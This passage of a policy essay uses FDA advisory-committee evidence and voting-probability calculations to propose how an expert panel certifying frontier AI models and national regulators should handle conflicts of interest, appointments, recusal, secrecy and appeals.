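The largest study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members who served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties. If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, these ratios would imply support of about 69% and 88% in these two groups.

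The study detected no difference in voting between members with ties to both the company and its competitors and members with no ties. Perhaps someone who earns money from several companies has less reason to please any one of them. The study can't prove that money changed votes, because a doctor who already believes in a company's drug is also more likely to join its advisory board. A panel that has to look impartial should exclude people with ties to the company whether or not money changes their votes.

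However, strict exclusion can reduce a panel's expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, found only a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. After Congress made it much harder for members with conflicts to take part, the average expertise of FDA committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose. AI has far fewer experts than medicine, so a total ban on past ties could do more damage.

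Members who represent the public can have conflicts of interest too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Many representatives did not mention these groups at the meeting. An AI panel should therefore ask its civil society members who funds their organisations and whether any of the funders are AI companies.

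The FDA rarely excludes anyone. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress, counted 496 invitations to meetings of the committees that review opioids and only 15 recusals. The FDA granted one waiver for a financial conflict, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies, partly because the stock was less than 5% of the member's investments. The waiver may well have been reasonable, but the FDA had not published how it makes such decisions, and guidance that a 2012 law required was still missing.

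### When officials ignore or avoid a committee

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that its actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) between 2010 and 2021. It eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that a committee supported and a third of those that a committee opposed. Many approvals of opposed drugs came years later, when there may have been new evidence, so they don't all mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. A year after a negative vote, 88% of the drugs were still unapproved.

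This high rate of agreement doesn't prove that committees have much influence, because officials decide when to consult them and can choose members likely to agree. About half of the voting members between 2017 and 2021 were temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The FDA's actions matched the temporary members' votes slightly more often than the permanent members', but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

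In 2025 the FDA went against three of the seven advisory committee votes counted by the investment bank Jefferies, compared with 16% in the previous five years, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, but the number of meetings clearly fell. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counted 14 meetings across the agency in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. Three officials told her that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to handle.

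In April 2025 the FDA also announced that it would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed, but people with an interest in the outcome could still join. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted wider access to certain peptides, small chains of amino acids that people inject for supposed health benefits. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported that the committee reviewing them would include people who promote them. In July 2026 the committee backed two peptides by eight votes to six, with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026). FDA staff had advised against them, which makes the vote highly unusual, as Semuels (2026) notes in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*. The peptides would have failed under a two-thirds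 rule.

### An invented panel of nine

A hypothetical nine-member panel shows how much a few biased members can matter. Each member judges a system correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The 0.8 is a guess, because nobody has measured how accurate such experts would be.

Suppose the system is unsafe. Under simple majority, the panel rejects it if at least five members are right. There are 126 ways to choose five members from nine, so the chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁴. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives:

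126(0.8)⁵(0.2)⁴ + 84(0.8)⁶(0.2)³ + 36(0.8)⁷(0.2)² + 9(0.8)⁸(0.2) + (0.8)⁹
= 0.066 + 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.980

The panel catches the unsafe system 98% of the time, although each member alone would catch it only 80% of the time.

Now suppose the developer has captured three members, who always vote to pass. At least five of the other six must vote to reject:

6(0.8)⁵(0.2) + (0.8)⁶ = 0.393 + 0.262 = 0.655

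The panel now catches the system only 66% of the time, which is worse than asking one honest member. If a system needs six votes to pass, four votes are enough to stop it, and the figure recovers to 90%:

15(0.8)⁴(0.2)² + 6(0.8)⁵(0.2) + (0.8)⁶ = 0.246 + 0.393 + 0.262 = 0.901

| Captured members | Unsafe system rejected, simple majority | Unsafe system rejected, six votes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
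| 0 | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 94% | 99% |
| 2 | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 66% | 90% |

The six-vote rule also stops more safe systems. With no captured members, a safe system passes if at least six of the nine are right:

84(0.8)⁶(0.2)³ + 36(0.8)⁷(0.2)² + 9(0.8)⁸(0.2) + (0.8)⁹
= 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.914

Under the stricter rule, the panel would wrongly refuse about 9% of safe systems, compared with 2% under simple majority. The stricter rule is probably still better for frontier models, because a developer can return with better evidence after a mistaken refusal, but nobody can recall an open model after a mistaken pass. Simple majority might be better for products that could do less harm.

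Members who always vote to pass are an extreme case. The FDA evidence suggests that most financial ties shift votes much less, though the effect of a seat on a company's advisory board may be closer to that extreme.

### Why a bigger panel may not help

The calculation assumes that members make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all nine vote according to the results of the same test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. Each member is still right 80% of the time, and nobody is captured. But they are all right or all wrong together, so the panel catches an unsafe system only 80% of the time. That figure would be the same for a panel of 900, and the six-vote rule doesn't change it.

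In practice, members would use some judgement of their own. Suppose the test completely misses the danger in 10% of unsafe systems, so every member votes to pass them. For the other 90%, members judge independently as before. Nine members would then catch 88% of unsafe systems (0.9 × 0.98), and adding members could not raise this above 90%.

Adding a second test that works differently would help more than adding panel members. If two tests each miss 20% of unsafe systems, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of unsafe systems get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if each test also wrongly flags 20% of safe systems and either can block a release, only 64% of safe systems pass (0.8 × 0.8). The panel should therefore investigate when the tests disagree instead of refusing automatically.

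On the EU panel, most members would depend on what three colleagues told them about a company's confidential files. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns about developers testing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. A certifying panel should have at least two teams of assessors report to it separately. Members could also record a provisional vote before discussing the case, so that the most confident member doesn't decide the outcome.

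### Seats and appointments

A panel needs people who have trained or tested frontier models, but current employees of a developer shouldn't vote. They can answer questions as witnesses, much as banks do when FATF assesses a country. Former employees are more useful as members because they know how developers work and no longer take orders from one. In the example, a nine-member panel with two captured members still has a 97% chance of rejecting an unsafe system under the six-vote rule, so two seats for people with recent industry ties would be a reasonable limit. Industry holds ten of the 22 seats on FINRA's board, which would be far too large a share for a panel that makes decisions about individual companies.

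The other seats could go to people from government, universities and civil society, as long as the panel as a whole understands computer security, biological risks and auditing. A member who represents the public but can't follow the evidence will probably vote with whoever explains it best and add little independent judgement.

No single official should appoint a majority of the panel. The peptide committee shows that whoever picks the members can easily determine the outcome, even after a ban on industry seats. An AI panel could use an open call for candidates, as the UN did, and have several bodies, such as a science academy, a consumer group and a government agency, each fill some of the seats. The law should also specify which cases must go to the panel, so that officials can't avoid an unwelcome vote by withholding a case.

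For each case, a public office could take a roster of about 40 experts, exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and draw nine at random while making sure that the group had the necessary skills. This would be safer because a developer would not know in advance which experts to befriend. Random assignment, which Gujarat used for auditors, would work better for choosing panel members than for choosing among the few organisations that can assess a frontier model, because there are many more qualified people than qualified organisations.

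### Terms, cooling-off periods and recusal

EU panel members need the Commission's approval to serve a second term, which gives them a reason not to annoy it. FDA committee members serve up to four years, but the health secretary can remove them sooner. Limiting experts to a single five-year term would mean they didn't need anyone's approval for a second. If about eight of the 40 experts on the roster left each year, it would also be hard for one government to replace them all quickly. The Supreme Court's recent rulings would make it harder to guarantee members of a US federal body protection from dismissal.

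A five-year wait after leaving an AI developer, like the one for accountants who chair the PCAOB, would exclude nearly everyone who has worked on a recent AI model. Two years would be more realistic, with a permanent ban on judging a former employer. Members should also have to sell their shares in AI companies before they join, and wait at least a year after leaving before they work for a company they have judged. The panel would have to pay well, because members would give up a lot of money to follow these rules.

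The panel's rules should list clearly when a member must recuse themselves. The list should include having received money from the developer in the past few years, working for an organisation that the developer pays or supplies, having close friends or family on its staff, and having recently worked for a direct competitor. Competitors belong on the list even though Pham-Kanter's study found no bias against drug companies among people with ties to their competitors, because a frontier developer has so few rivals that each could gain billions if one of its products were kept off the market. Someone other than the panel's chair should decide disputed cases and publish the reasons, which the FDA has failed to do consistently.

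The voting rule also has to cover recusals. If three of the nine members step aside and passing still takes six votes, all six remaining members have to vote yes. If each independently has an 80% chance of voting to pass a safe system, it would pass only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Substitutes from the roster would solve this. The EU already keeps a reserve list, though it uses the list to replace experts who leave.

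### Secrets, dissents and appeals

Some evidence about hacking or biological weapons will be classified, and members can read it only if a government gives them security clearance. That government can quietly remove a member by refusing or withdrawing clearance. If only two or three members have clearance, the others have to trust them, and the panel loses much of the benefit of having nine members. It would be better to clear everyone on the roster before any cases arrive, and to let members challenge a refusal before a judge who can see the reasons.

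The panel should publish the vote and the reasons for any dissent, because a buyer learns much more from an eight-to-six result than from a certificate alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended notes of dissent for the UN panel, but it also wanted to let an advisory council change the wording of reports by a two-thirds vote, to gain political support. This might be acceptable in a summary of research, but nobody outside a certifying panel should be able to edit its findings.

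Publishing each member's vote by name would be more controversial. A member who hopes to work in industry might hesitate to vote publicly against a powerful company. But researchers could study bias on FDA committees only because they could match each member's votes with their financial interests. The panel could reduce the pressure on members by releasing the names a year or two after the vote.

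A developer should be able to appeal to a second panel made up of different members of the roster, and then to the public agency or court that has the final say. If the first panel found a serious danger, the model should stay off the market during the appeal, but the second panel should have to decide within a few weeks. New evidence should lead to a new application instead of an appeal. Daval and colleagues found eight drugs on which an FDA committee voted twice. Six lost the first vote and won the second, and the FDA approved all eight. A second chance can correct a mistake, but it can also reward persistence, so the developer should have to show what has changed.

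### When the panel judges a country

Most of these rules assume that the main threat is a developer trying to buy a pass. When the panel judges countries, members may also want a rival to fail. Suppose three of the nine members always vote to refuse a country that deserves its certificate. Under the six-vote rule, all six of the others must vote for the country, which happens only 26% of the time. Under a simple majority, its chance of getting the certificate rises to 66%. A panel that judges both developers and countries may therefore need a different voting rule for each, with a simple majority for countries and stricter limits on who may vote on them.

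Nationals of the country under review should not vote. Their government can affect their careers, grants and families, so few outsiders would trust a pass that depended on their votes, even if they voted honestly. They should still help the panel understand their country's laws and correct factual mistakes. Neither the resolution that founded the UN's panel nor the regulation on the EU's panel bars members from judging their own country, since neither panel grades countries.

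Experts from a country's close allies or bitter rivals can be as biased as its own nationals, so barring nationals is not enough. The panel can't exclude everyone whose government has an opinion about the United States or China, because too few candidates would be left. It could allow at most one voting member from any country and two from any military or trade alliance, and let the country under review object to one member without giving a reason. Government officials should not vote, although FATF relies on them as assessors, because an official who votes against a powerful country may face consequences at home.

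Cooling-off periods would have to cover government work as well as industry jobs. A former minister or intelligence official shouldn't judge their own country's regulator, and probably not a rival's either. Security clearance is a harder problem, because a country is unlikely to show its secrets to a panel of foreigners. The panel could base its decision on evidence that all its voting members can read, and refuse the certificate if that isn't enough to judge whether the regulator does its job.

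A country usually has no court to appeal to, so a second group from the roster, with no members from the countries represented in the first, could rehear the case. The panel would also have to decide whether other governments should wait for the rehearing before they restrict trade. A short delay is reasonable if the regulator lacks staff, but not if it has just approved a dangerous model.
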